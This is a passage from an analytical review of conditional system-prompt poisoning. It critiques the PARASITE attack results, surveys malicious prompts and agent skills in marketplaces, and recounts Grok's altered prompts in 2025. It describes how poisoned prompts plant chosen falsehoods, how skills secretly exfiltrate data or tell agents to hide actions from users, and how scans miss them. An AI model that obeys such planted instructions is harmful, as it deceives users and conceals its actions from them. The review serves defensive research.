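The benign scores look low because the model had already answered half of the benign questions incorrectly. The target scores start near 100 because the researchers chose questions that the model had answered correctly. Llama 2 7B is an exception, scoring only 54.0 under the ordinary prompt, so its drop to 33.4 is less impressive than the other models' drops.

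### How selective the attack was

The poisoned prompts met the search objective. In five of the six open-weight models, they lowered target scores from above 95 to around 30, though none contained an instruction to answer incorrectly.

Part of that drop could reflect general damage, since a prompt that makes a model worse at quizzes will also make it worse at the target questions. Llama 3.1 lost about 30% of its benign score. If it had lost the same proportion on the target questions, its target score would have been about 70, but it was 27.5. The same calculation gives 84 for DeepSeek, which scored 28.2, and 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 69.5. Most of the effect in the open-weight models was therefore specific to the target, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a smaller target-specific effect.

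GPT-4o-mini is the most troubling case, even though the attack on it was only half successful. Its benign score rose by about three points under the poisoned prompts, so an operator who compared one with the ordinary prompt on quiz questions would have preferred the poisoned one. The average also doesn't show how the failures were distributed. With ten target questions, a score of 52.4 could mean that the model got about half of the questions wrong in nearly every phrasing and the rest right, or that its answers to all of them varied with the phrasing. An attacker could make good use of the first kind of prompt, but under the second the model would often give pupils the correct answer.

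Qwen2.5, for example, wavered in this way when the target question was which journalist first reported the My Lai massacre, the killing of Vietnamese civilians by American soldiers in 1968. The correct answer is Seymour Hersh. Across four rewordings of the question, the poisoned model answered Hersh once, David Halberstam twice and *The New York Times* once. Halberstam was also a famous reporter of the Vietnam War. In another example, DeepSeek gave the Austrian physicist Christian Doppler's nationality as German. These errors are close to the truth, which makes them hard to spot and easy to mistake for the ordinary errors of a small model.

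Attacks on commercial models were much less effective when the condition was unstated than when it was stated plainly. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4 how to respond to a certain trigger, it complied almost every time. GPT-4.1-nano, one of the newer models that Pham and Le attacked, still scored 81.8 on its target questions after both stages. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but hiding the condition seems to make the attack less reliable.

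### Contributions of the two stages

Whole-prompt rewriting accounted for much of the attack's effect on some open-weight models, lowering target F1 by between 30 and 48 points on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. These intermediate prompts were fluent, so they could not be recognised as poisoned by clumsy language. They were also less dependable. On Llama 2 7B, they raised the target score from 54.0 to 79.2, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. One possible reason is that the researchers scored the candidates on GPT-4o-mini at this stage, so what the rewriting model learned may not have applied to a different model.

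Rewriting alone had very little effect on the commercial models. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's target score from 99.3 to 94.5, and the word-level changes then lowered it to 52.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 99.6 to 96.6 after rewriting and to 69.5 after the word-level changes.

Pham and Le also applied the word-level search directly to the hand-written prompt, without rewriting it first. On Llama 2 13B, this left the benign score at 81.9 and lowered the target score to 41.4, a gap of about 40 points. The full method produced scores of 66.8 and 32.7, a gap of 34. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that starting from a rewritten prompt is consistently better. Llama 3.1 also kept most of its general ability with the hand-written start, scoring 62.6 on benign questions, but its target score fell only to 50.1. On Qwen2.5 the hand-written start worked badly, with a target score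 of 61.4. The rewriting stage made the attack stronger, but on some models it also caused a large part of the damage to other answers.

### Making the model give a chosen answer

An attacker who wants pupils to believe that Scott reached the South Pole first needs a tutor that gives that particular false answer, which is harder than making it give any wrong answer. To test this harder aim, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods. They selected ten questions each on misconceptions, conspiracy theories, stereotypes, health and history, and five on politics, and chose a false answer for each. For example, the false answer to the question of why Russia is a member of the European Union treats Russia as a member.

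The search used questions with two answer options, one true and one false. The researchers then tested the same prompts on questions with four options and on questions with free-form answers. Target F1 measures agreement with the attacker's answer, so a higher score means a more successful attack. The table compares the poisoned prompts with no system prompt.

| Model and format | Benign F1, no system prompt | Benign F1, poisoned | Target F1, no system prompt | Target F1, poisoned |
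|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, two options | 52.3 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four options | 57.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, free answer | 52.9 | 41.6 | 48.2 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B, two options | 53.1 | 55.3 | 39.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B, four options | 28.2 | 31.7 | 25.1 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B, free answer | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 56.3 |

Without any attack, Qwen2.5 gave the false answer about half the time, because TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to get wrong. The poisoned prompts increased that rate by about 22 percentage points with two answer options and 17 with four. The four-option result is evidence that the prompts did more than make the model prefer a certain letter, since the search had used only two options.

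The free-answer format is the closest to what a pupil sees, but the evidence from it is weak. Qwen2.5 scored 58.6 with the ordinary hand-written prompt, so the poison added only 3.6 points, while replacing no prompt with an honest one had changed the score by about 10. With 55 target questions, a difference of 3.6 points may well be due to chance. DeepSeek scored about nine points higher with the poisoned prompt than with no system prompt. The ordinary prompt isn't a useful comparison for DeepSeek because the researchers wrote it for multiple choice, and almost all of the model's free answers under it were wrong.

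The scoring of free answers adds further doubt. A program matched each reply to the listed option with the most similar meaning and counted that as the model's answer. Such programs can rate a sentence as similar to its negation. If a tutor replied that Scott was not the first to reach the Pole, the program might match the reply to "Scott". Some of the false answers in the table, under both poisoned and ordinary prompts, could therefore be true replies that were scored as false.

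With two options and the ordinary prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 19.7 on benign questions and 44.0 on target questions. The poisoned prompts raised these scores to 35.1 and 61.9. Guessing between two options would give a score of about 50 on benign questions, so Llama 2 must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of the increase on target questions may therefore have come from the model getting better at choosing an option.

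*PARASITE* reports a target score of 45.0 for GPT-4o-mini when the model chooses between two options, but none without the poison. The attack is dangerous if the model would otherwise have chosen the false option 10% of the time, but it had no effect if the model would have done so 45% of the time anyway. Strong evidence that PARASITE can plant a chosen falsehood therefore exists only for small open-weight models that pick from a list.

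### The claim of minimal degradation

The abstract of the published version reports a reduction of up to 70% in F1 on targeted queries, "with minimal degradation to general capabilities". The 70% figure is right for the largest drops in target score, which were 72 points on both Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. Target scores fell by only 47 points on GPT-4o-mini and 30 points on GPT-3.5, which the abstract lists as tested models in the same sentence.

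The second claim is overstated. All six open-weight models had lower benign F1 than with the ordinary prompt, by 11 points on average. Pythia lost the least, about 6 points, and Llama 3.1 the most, about 19. The loss is larger when measured by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, which fell from 82.6% to 57.1% for Llama 2 13B. Some of that may be a change in style, since a model that answers in a full sentence cannot exactly match a two-word reference. Either way, the product changed for every user, including those who did not ask the target question.

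Pham and Le acknowledge losses of about 20 points for Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 figure compares the poisoned prompts with no system prompt, and the loss is about 6 points when they are compared with the ordinary prompt. Pham and Le explain that the search includes benign questions to keep the model useful enough, and that they never aimed to improve its other answers. That goal is reasonable for an attacker, but it is a weaker standard than minimal degradation.

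A school that replaced its own prompt with a poisoned one could notice its tutor getting worse at history, but a school that used the downloaded prompt from the start might well blame the model. The worst losses also occurred in models that few schools would choose for a tutor today.

A single benign average also doesn't show which answers changed. The model initially answered half of the benign questions incorrectly, so gains on those can offset losses on the rest. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 68.2 to 71.4, but the poisoning might still have made some correct answers wrong. The reference answers are also imperfect. When asked where the American part of the Live Aid concert took place, Qwen2.5 correctly named John F. Kennedy Stadium but got no credit because the reference was "Philadelphia". Such errors affect every prompt, so they distort individual scores more than comparisons between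 prompts.

The test was even less informative about questions close to the target. Pham and Le suggest that a prompt tuned to "Are COVID vaccines safe?" will also influence the answer to "Are vaccines safe?", and that this may explain some of the losses on benign questions. The 1,000 benign questions were general trivia, and few would have been close to any given target. A poisoned tutor might keep its average score on them while also misdating Amundsen's expedition or giving Scott's ship the wrong name. These related errors could help or hurt an attacker, since a consistent set of errors is more persuasive but also gives a teacher more chances to notice.

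Adding more benign questions to the search did not help Llama 2 13B. The researchers attribute this to a real conflict between spoiling one answer and keeping the rest, but they also suggest that the damage depends on how general the target question is. They left the matter for later work.

### Model size, thresholds and misspellings

Pham and Le used Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to test whether larger models, whose factual knowledge may be harder to override, resist this kind of attack better. The full method beat rewriting alone at every size, and the larger models kept higher benign scores under attack. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at following the honest part of the prompt. If that is right, a better model would make a poisoned prompt harder to notice. However, 32 billion parameters is modest and all the models came from one family, so the trend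 may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

The strength of the attack also depended on how many of the 11 phrasings of the target question had to fail before the search could stop. Qwen2.5 gave the attacker's chosen answer about half the time when only one had to fail, and over 80% of the time when eight or more did, while its benign score stayed at around 62. As the requirement rose, DeepSeek's score on the untargeted test fell from about 40 to about 10, with a modest loss on benign questions. The method can therefore produce stronger attacks than the tables above show.

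*PARASITE* also tests how much the attack depends on misspellings. It compares the results with a score of 67.9 for the full method, but this number matches the average of Qwen2.5's benign score (62.8) and target score (73.0) on two options. A reader who took 67.9 for the target score would misjudge how much the misspellings contribute. The results of rewriting alone are easier to interpret, and show that fluent prompts can lower target scores substantially on some open-weight models but have little effect on GPT-4o-mini. Pham and Le also report that the poison often survived when another model corrected the text, at least in multiple-choice tasks.

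### Doubtful entries in the tables

Two tables in the published paper contain the same figures in almost every cell, although their rows name different models. Separate experiments on different models are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so at least one table probably contains a copying error. Until the authors correct or explain the match, neither table is good evidence about the models it names.

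Another error concerns ECLIPSE, a jailbreaking method that the researchers adapted for comparison. It adds gibberish or irrelevant text, which ruined performance on almost everything and left Llama 3.1 with a benign score of 12.5 and a target score of 9.5. The gap is about 3, but the paper prints −30.0, the value from the row above. It also prints −30.0 for Pythia, where the correct gap is about −1. The correct figures still support the conclusion that ECLIPSE fails as a selective attack.

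The composition of the benign set is also unclear for one model. Half of the set is described as questions the model answered incorrectly with the ordinary prompt, but Llama 2 13B matched the reference exactly on 82.6% of its set with that prompt. Its benign set must have differed from the description, which makes its large drop hard to compare with the others.

The number of unseen paraphrases matters more. The paper gives it as 100 per target question in one place and 10 in another. GPT-4o-mini's exact-match score of 99.09% under the ordinary prompt equals 109 correct answers out of 110, which fits ten questions, each asked in its original wording and ten paraphrases. For the open-weight models, five of the six exact-match scores under the ordinary prompt are whole percentages, as expected if each of the 100 questions was asked once, in its original wording. If so, the test was easier under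 the ordinary prompt than under the poisoned one, and rewording alone could explain some of the drop. It probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because rewording barely lowered GPT-4o-mini's score under the ordinary prompt, but small open-weight models may be more sensitive.

### Conditions the tests left out

Every test consisted of a single question and answer, so the results don't show whether the effect would last through a longer conversation. A pupil may ask about the South Pole after twenty exchanges about the Vikings. An instruction about the South Pole would still be there for the model to read, but an effect that depends on small shifts in probability might weaken once thousands of other words surround it.

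The length of the prompts raises a similar doubt. The search limited them to 150 words, whereas a product's prompt can be much longer. A school would probably add its own name, the pupils' age and a few rules of conduct, and any of these additions would change the text that the attacker tuned.

The school may also run the prompt on a different model. *CAIN* describes the attack as transferable across model architectures, but its main experiments repeated the word-level search for each model and measured transfer only from one answer format to another. A prompt that exploits a quirk of one model's probabilities may not work on another model or on a later version of the same one. An attacker who uploads a prompt to a marketplace usually can't control which model people use it with, so transfer between models is one of the most important gaps in the evidence.

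Some tasks may not suit the attack. Pham and Le tried to make GPT-4o-mini change its verdict on one conference submission while judging others as before. On 20 other papers, ten accepted and ten rejected, the ordinary and poisoned prompts each matched the real decisions only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the model judged papers so poorly even with the ordinary prompt, the experiment could not test whether the attack was selective. The researchers suspect that when a model is a biased judge, changing one of its verdicts also shifts many others.

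All the tests were in English. None involved human participants, so they measured whether a model gave a false answer, not whether anyone believed it. The researchers argue that a run of correct answers would make the false one more credible, but they base this on earlier psychology research, not on their own results.

The choice of models is the other large limitation. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the commercial models were cheap or old even in 2025. The team compressed the open-weight models to 8-bit numbers to imitate the usual conditions of deployment, which can slightly alter a model's answers. *SPECTRE*, an entry in the attack catalogue of the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, lists the same generation of models and attributes the findings to the original paper. A current model could be harder to mislead about a well-known fact such as the one about Amundsen. The attack is most useful for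 facts that the model knows less reliably, and a pupil is also least likely to notice errors in those.

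## What surveys of prompt and assistant marketplaces have found

A poisoned history tutor can do harm only after someone adopts it, so the risk depends on where people get prompts and who reads the text before it is used. Since 2023, researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of prompts and assistants and counted the harmful ones. The harmful share they report ranges from one in a thousand to more than half, mainly because they counted different things.

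### Where people get prompts

PromptBase sells the text of prompts. Sellers can hardly show the full text before a sale, so buyers have to rely largely on the description. FlowGPT lets people share prompts and run them on the site, and each author decides whether others can read the instructions. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, went through every category on FlowGPT and found 34,345 assistants, 73% of them with readable instructions. They also cite a figure of hundreds of thousands for the site. Once someone has copied a prompt, its author can't change that copy.

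OpenAI's GPT Store offers hosted assistants. OpenAI reported that people had created three million custom GPTs, but Hou and colleagues give that figure as the number in the store. The largest collections researchers have assembled are about a quarter of that size. Hou's team could reconstruct the hidden instructions of only 3.5% of the GPTs in their data. The maker of a hosted assistant can also rewrite it at any time, and users have no earlier copy to compare it with.

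In 2024, OpenAI and the assistant store Coze said they regularly reviewed assistants and removed those that broke their rules. OpenAI's methods included an automatic filter for harmful text. Over five months, Hou and colleagues saw 5,462 assistants disappear from the stores they followed and attributed 132 of these removals to rule-breaking. To test the controls, they built a task manager on the GPT Store and a note-taking assistant on FlowGPT, each with an attached file of phishing addresses from a public dataset. Both platforms let them publish the assistants. A filter can recognise a list of known phishing sites much more easily than a false sentence about polar exploration.

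Developers also take prompts from public code repositories, where they can read the text before using it. In *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) list prompts, data, models and code among the materials that language-model projects get from others. In the literature up to December 2024, they found 218 works on the risks of such materials but only 11 on the risks of the platforms that distribute them.

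The newest channel is the skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Skills first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in October 2025. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) explains that the agent's system prompt contains only the name, location and short description of each skill, and that the agent loads the rest when a task seems to match. The agent would therefore load the full text of a skill called "history tutor" only when someone asked about history, and would then treat that text as instructions.

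The number of skills has grown very quickly. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two sites, skills.rest and skillsmp, in January 2026. A later count found 12.6 times as many, which would be about 1.2 million. Both sites listed skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them.

Other marketplaces began scanning skills automatically after reports of malicious ones. According to *Context Matters* (2026), they show users a verdict on each skill with a short explanation. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes how ClawHub, one of the main open registries, scans skills after publication, looking for known malicious files, passwords written into the code and explicit prompt injections.

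An installed skill is a copy, like a downloaded prompt, but its author may still be able to change what it does. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues identified, 118 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere. A skill's author can replace that code without changing the file the user installed.

### Assistants with harmful text

Hou and colleagues collected 786,036 assistants from six stores and obtained the instructions of 57,317 of them. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 1 in 14 categories, including violence, sexual content, spam and politics. A separate program searched the instructions for 31,783 words that the team considered toxic. The team counted an assistant as having "malicious intent" if its scores totaled at least 0.6 and its instructions contained at least two of those words.

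| Store | Assistants collected | Instructions obtained | Share of those counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.2% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.3% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.3% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | not tested |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.8% |

The overall share was 27.9%, or 15,996 assistants, but 13,562 of them were on FlowGPT. The figure for Character.AI is probably too high, because the team found assistants there by searching for terms from the toxic list.

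The method also can't establish that an assistant is "malicious". The most frequent listed words included "intimate", "love", "violent", "fight" and "power". Many of these assistants were probably made for sexual or violent role play, which may break a store's rules but doesn't deceive the person using it. An honest tutor on the world wars could easily contain two of the words, although it would also need a high enough score from the model to be labelled that way.

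In another test, more relevant to poisoned prompts, the team had Llama 3 compare each assistant's public description with its instructions, for the 42,892 assistants where they had both. Llama 3 rated 35% of the pairs as inconsistent, usually because details didn't match or information was missing, so many of the descriptions may just have been careless. But one FlowGPT assistant described as "the most secure AI source" had code for computer viruses in its instructions. The poisoned history tutor would probably pass this test, since its description would fit everything in the prompt except one sentence about the South Pole.

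The team also selected assistants by keyword and asked them to do harmful tasks, such as writing a phishing email. They found 616 that could do at least one kind of harm effectively, including 171 in the disinformation category. The disinformation assistants produced falsehoods for a user who had asked for them, unlike the tutor in the South Pole example, whose pupil wants the truth.

Audits of custom GPTs alone have found lower figures. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues that examined 755,297 custom GPTs and found 2,051 that violated policy, for example by leaking private data or generating harmful content. That is about 0.3%, a tenth of the share that Hou's team counted as malicious among the GPTs whose instructions they had.

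### Assistants made for criminals

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for assistants that help people commit crimes. "Malla" is their abbreviation for a malicious application built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and identified 14 such services for sale. They also searched Poe and FlowGPT for 73 keywords taken from the criminal listings and found 749 projects. A classifier flagged 571 of these based on their titles, descriptions or other visible text.

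They then asked these projects for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, making each request three times. A project counted as malicious if at least one of the three replies was usable, which for code meant it compiled. 198 projects met this standard, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Requiring only one success in three attempts is lenient, but the test is more convincing than a count of toxic words because it checks what the assistant will produce.

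Users of these assistants know what they are getting, and the victims are third parties who receive the phishing email or the malware. The study is therefore poor evidence about prompts that deceive their own users, but better evidence about how platforms respond to complaints. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. In March 2024, FlowGPT had not replied, and 63 of the 73 malicious projects on FlowGPT and 87 of the 125 on Poe were still available. Those on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects.

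### Agent skills

Skill scans are more relevant to poisoned prompts, because the person who installs a malicious skill is usually its victim. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it showed behaviour such as stealing passwords, sending data out without permission or manipulating the agent, and if the evidence pointed to intent and not to a mistake. They narrowed the 98,380 skills down in stages:

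- A program compared all scripts and instructions with 14 suspicious patterns, and GPT-5.2 looked for manipulation in the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
- The researchers ran each candidate three to five times in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords, with a limit of 60 seconds. They recorded network connections, file changes and system calls, and 762 skills did something suspicious.
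- Two researchers independently examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157, and all 85 imitated well-known brands, so the total reflects one campaign more than the habits of skill authors. The two sites later removed or delisted every skill the team reported.

Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from Lobehub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. They defined a malicious skill as one that would harm the user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. A small model ranked each skill's passages by how much attention the model paid to them, on the assumption that an instruction must attract attention to work. A larger model then judged the top five passages. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills in full and confirmed 131 as malicious, classing another 80 as tools for security testing and 27 as false alarms.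 The remaining 121 stayed in dispute, so the true number among the flagged skills could be well above 131. The scan probably missed others, since at the same setting the method had caught only about half of the malicious skills planted in a laboratory test.

Scanners that don't check their results by hand give much higher figures:

| Source of the figure | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
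| ClawHub's own scan, in *Context Matters* | Skills reported as suspicious | 46.8% |
| Skills.sh's own scan, in *Context Matters* | Skills reported as suspicious | 23% |
| Audit of 31,132 skills, in *SkillProbe* | At least one security weakness | 26.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, in Liu and colleagues | Skills flagged as critical | 10.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
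| Etteib and colleagues | Malicious content, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.10% |

*Context Matters* concludes that the marketplaces' own figures reflect a very large number of either malicious skills or false alarms. Hand-checked counts suggest mostly false alarms. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills out of 30,228 on ClawHub. But the real share has probably been higher at times. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry, implying a total of about 4,000 skills at the time. Later growth and the removal of planted skills could explain most of the difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), the audit of 31,132 skills, warns that such counts can be biased because malicious skills are more likely than others to have disappeared before anyone counts them.

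Most of the confirmed skills were designed to steal passwords or take control of a computer. Etteib and colleagues found that 82 of the 131 disguised a harmful purpose as something useful. Of these, 35 stole passwords or other secrets and 34 installed malicious software. Only two had prompt injection as their main purpose, and both planted more hidden skills.

A few cases come closer to the history tutor. An email skill found by Liu and colleagues instructed the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of messages and not to mention this to the user. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill, but three lines added to the original 484 made it upload the user's files. Two others did nothing harmful until a codeword appeared. So some skill authors do publish plain instructions that work against the user, hide them in otherwise useful text, and make harm depend on a condition. However,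 none of these skills gave a false answer to a chosen question.

A stock-analysis skill in Etteib and colleagues' collection sent all its requests through a server that the attacker controlled, so the attacker could have altered the market data on its way back. The researchers classed the skill as credential theft and do not report that the attacker changed any data.

### How a poisoned tutor would have fared

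None of these studies describes a prompt that makes a model answer most questions well and a chosen few falsely. This is only weak evidence that no such prompts exist, because their methods would probably have missed them.

The history tutor contains none of the sexual or violent language that Hou's team counted, and a search for criminal assistants would not have found it. If its author had published it as a skill with a stated condition, GPT-5.2 might have flagged the sentence about the South Pole as manipulation. Liu and colleagues would then have run the tutor and watched for stolen passwords, unexpected connections, disguised code and attempts to gain extra privileges. The tutor does none of these things, so it would not have reached the human reviewers who confirmed whether skills were malicious.

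Three to five test runs would also probably have missed the one poisoned question. Even if a run had included it, the monitoring software recorded only what a skill did to the computer and its network, not whether its answers were true.

Time limits cause a similar problem for detecting ordinary malware. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious. They report that 93% contained dormant triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds, and they call their total of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. But their classification of the sample has no category for harmless skills other than security tools, so the 93% is not an estimate of how many were attacks.

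The attention-based scan by Etteib and colleagues has a better chance of detecting a stated condition. They define harm to the agent's intended operation broadly enough to include a false answer, and the second model might flag a sentence that ordered one. The scan has much less to find when the condition is unstated, because there might be no incriminating passage for the second model or the human reviewers to judge.

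Limited access to prompt text also restricts what these surveys can find. Hou and colleagues had the instructions for only 7% of the assistants they collected. Some samples also leave out the prompts that would give an attacker the largest audience. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub, scanned in July and August 2026, but excludes the most popular skills because they are already under scrutiny. Checking those skills for malware would not necessarily reveal instructions to give a false answer.

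A rough calculation shows how much the sensitivity of a survey matters. If a check of $n$ randomly chosen prompts finds no poisoned ones, and it would detect a poisoned prompt with probability $d$, then with 95% confidence the share of poisoned prompts is below about

$$\frac{3}{n \times d}$$

Hou's team checked 57,317 sets of instructions. If their tests detected every poisoned prompt, finding none would put the share below one in 19,000. If the tests detected only one poisoned prompt in a hundred, the limit would rise to about one in 190, which would allow more than 4,000 poisoned prompts among the 786,036 assistants. That detection rate is only an assumption, since nobody has measured how well these tests detect conditional poisoning. The sample was also not random.

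Someone who discovered a poisoned prompt might also have trouble recording it where others would look. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models. The standard fields describe faults in code, and a prompt that makes an AI tutor misname an explorer doesn't involve faulty code. The fields have no place to record that harm came about through a model's response to a prompt.

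Conditionally poisoned prompts may also be rare. Passwords are a common target among the confirmed skills, probably because thieves can use or sell them at once. The author of a poisoned tutor has to wait for the right question and may never learn whether anyone believed the answer. That makes the attack unattractive to an ordinary thief, but less so to someone who wants to promote a product or influence an election.

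## Reported cases of altered system prompts and shared instructions

Reported cases begin with someone noticing something wrong, so they don't depend on what a survey's tests can recognise. The clearest cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its system prompt changed in February and May 2025 in ways the company later disowned. In July 2025 an outsider got a destructive prompt into an Amazon coding assistant. Early in 2026 a security researcher used a site for sharing agent skills to show how an attack could spread.

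Grok gave altered answers to real users. Amazon sent the hostile prompt to its customers, but a programming error stopped it from working. The attack through shared skills was a demonstration and the only one of the four cases that used a marketplace. In the other three, the text changed at the company that made the product.

### Grok and the sources on Musk and Trump, February 2025

xAI both develops Grok and runs it as a product, so no independent operator stood between the person who edited the prompt and the people who used the chatbot. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation of Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering. He said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. The employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".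 According to Jackson (2025), in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”*, Babuschkin added that the employee had seen negative posts on X, Musk's social network, and thought the change would help, and that the company's code reviewers had missed it.

VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's statements are compatible if the employee's line was part of a larger set of changes that reviewers only skimmed. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives roughly that version, saying that reviewers missed the line before a larger update. But the whole account comes from one executive, who had an interest in presenting the edit as one newcomer's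 mistake.

The new line instructed Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to a 23 February post by a user known as Wyatt Walls, which appears in Latin Times' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Programmed to Refuse Fact-Checking Him*, the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. It therefore removed some of the evidence Grok would use to compose an answer, but didn't dictate the answer. Similarly, if the history tutor's prompt had instructed it to disregard any book that credits Amundsen, the tutor might still name him, because the model learned the fact in training.

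Grok's answers were similarly uneven when users asked who spreads the most misinformation, usually on X. When Grok's reasoning was visible, it mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that its journalists could reproduce this once. However, *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a Business Insider article in which Grok called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of misinformation. Walls also got Grok to attack both men in obscene terms while the instruction was in place. These are single conversations, and none of the reports compares many answers with and without the instruction, so there is no equivalent of an attack success rate. The reports also describe no change in Grok's answers on other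 subjects, which makes this the nearest real example of a conditionally altered prompt.

Users found the line when one of them told Grok to print all the instructions it followed when looking for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and the list included the new rule. This was easier than it would be with most products. Grok had been naming Musk and Trump freely in the days before, so people who followed the subject could see that something had changed, and it would reveal its prompt to anyone who asked. Babuschkin said that xAI left its prompts unprotected on purpose, so that users could see what the company asks of the model. The Decoder points out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a precaution against the text appearing in replies by accident. If Grok had been as good at refusing such requests as the model that Wallace and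 colleagues trained, users would have had only its answers as evidence of the change.

No report gives the time of the edit. xAI had released Grok 3 only the week before, so if the employee was reacting to posts about that model, the line was in the prompt for a few days at most. By the morning of Sunday 23 February, Grok was mentioning Trump again in its answer to the misinformation question. Babuschkin said that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk had not been involved, and that the system was working as it should. He was right that openness led to a quick correction, but it was social network users who caught a change that xAI's reviewers were supposed to catch.

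On 24 February, the day after the correction, Grok's answer to Nolan was that Musk "amplifies disinformation". By 13 April, according to The Decoder, answers from both Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named either man and instead described the question as difficult and inconclusive, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. In a later article, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder adds that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed in the meantime. The outlet suspects that the company had fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way.

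That is possible, but a few questions from one outlet can't establish it. Refusing to name a single worst offender is also a defensible answer. Two different models changed in the same way, which suggests a shared cause, such as the search results they drew on, though xAI could have retrained both. A company can certainly produce this sort of behaviour without changing the prompt. Anthropic did so openly in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Anthropic first located the part of the model's internal activity that represented the bridge and then amplified it. A user who printed that model's system prompt would have found nothing unusual.

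### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

The second edit came less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, according to xAI. In a statement that Platformer quotes, the company called it an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for the bot that answers people on X. xAI didn't say who had made it. According to IT-Online, a South African technology site, the company also admitted in the statement that someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes, whereas in February, by the company's account, reviewers had overlooked a line.

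According to xAI, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got the supposed wording from Grok, but Platformer warns that chatbots make things up, including about themselves. The February line doesn't need the same caution because Babuschkin confirmed it.

Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. Users had asked about the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max, cuts to the American health programme Medicaid, a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog. When users objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject.

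The altered xAI prompt was a very poor conditional prompt by Pham and Le's standards. Whoever wrote it seems to have wanted a particular answer on one topic, but it spoiled answers to many benign questions on other topics. The condition may have been so vague that the model treated the instruction as relevant everywhere, but nobody outside xAI can check this without the prompt's text.

The failure also made the edit easy to discover without extracting the prompt, because Grok's replies on X were public and plainly off the subject. Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, documented the behaviour on the day it began, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause, because someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for the effect on everything else, would edit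 the prompt.

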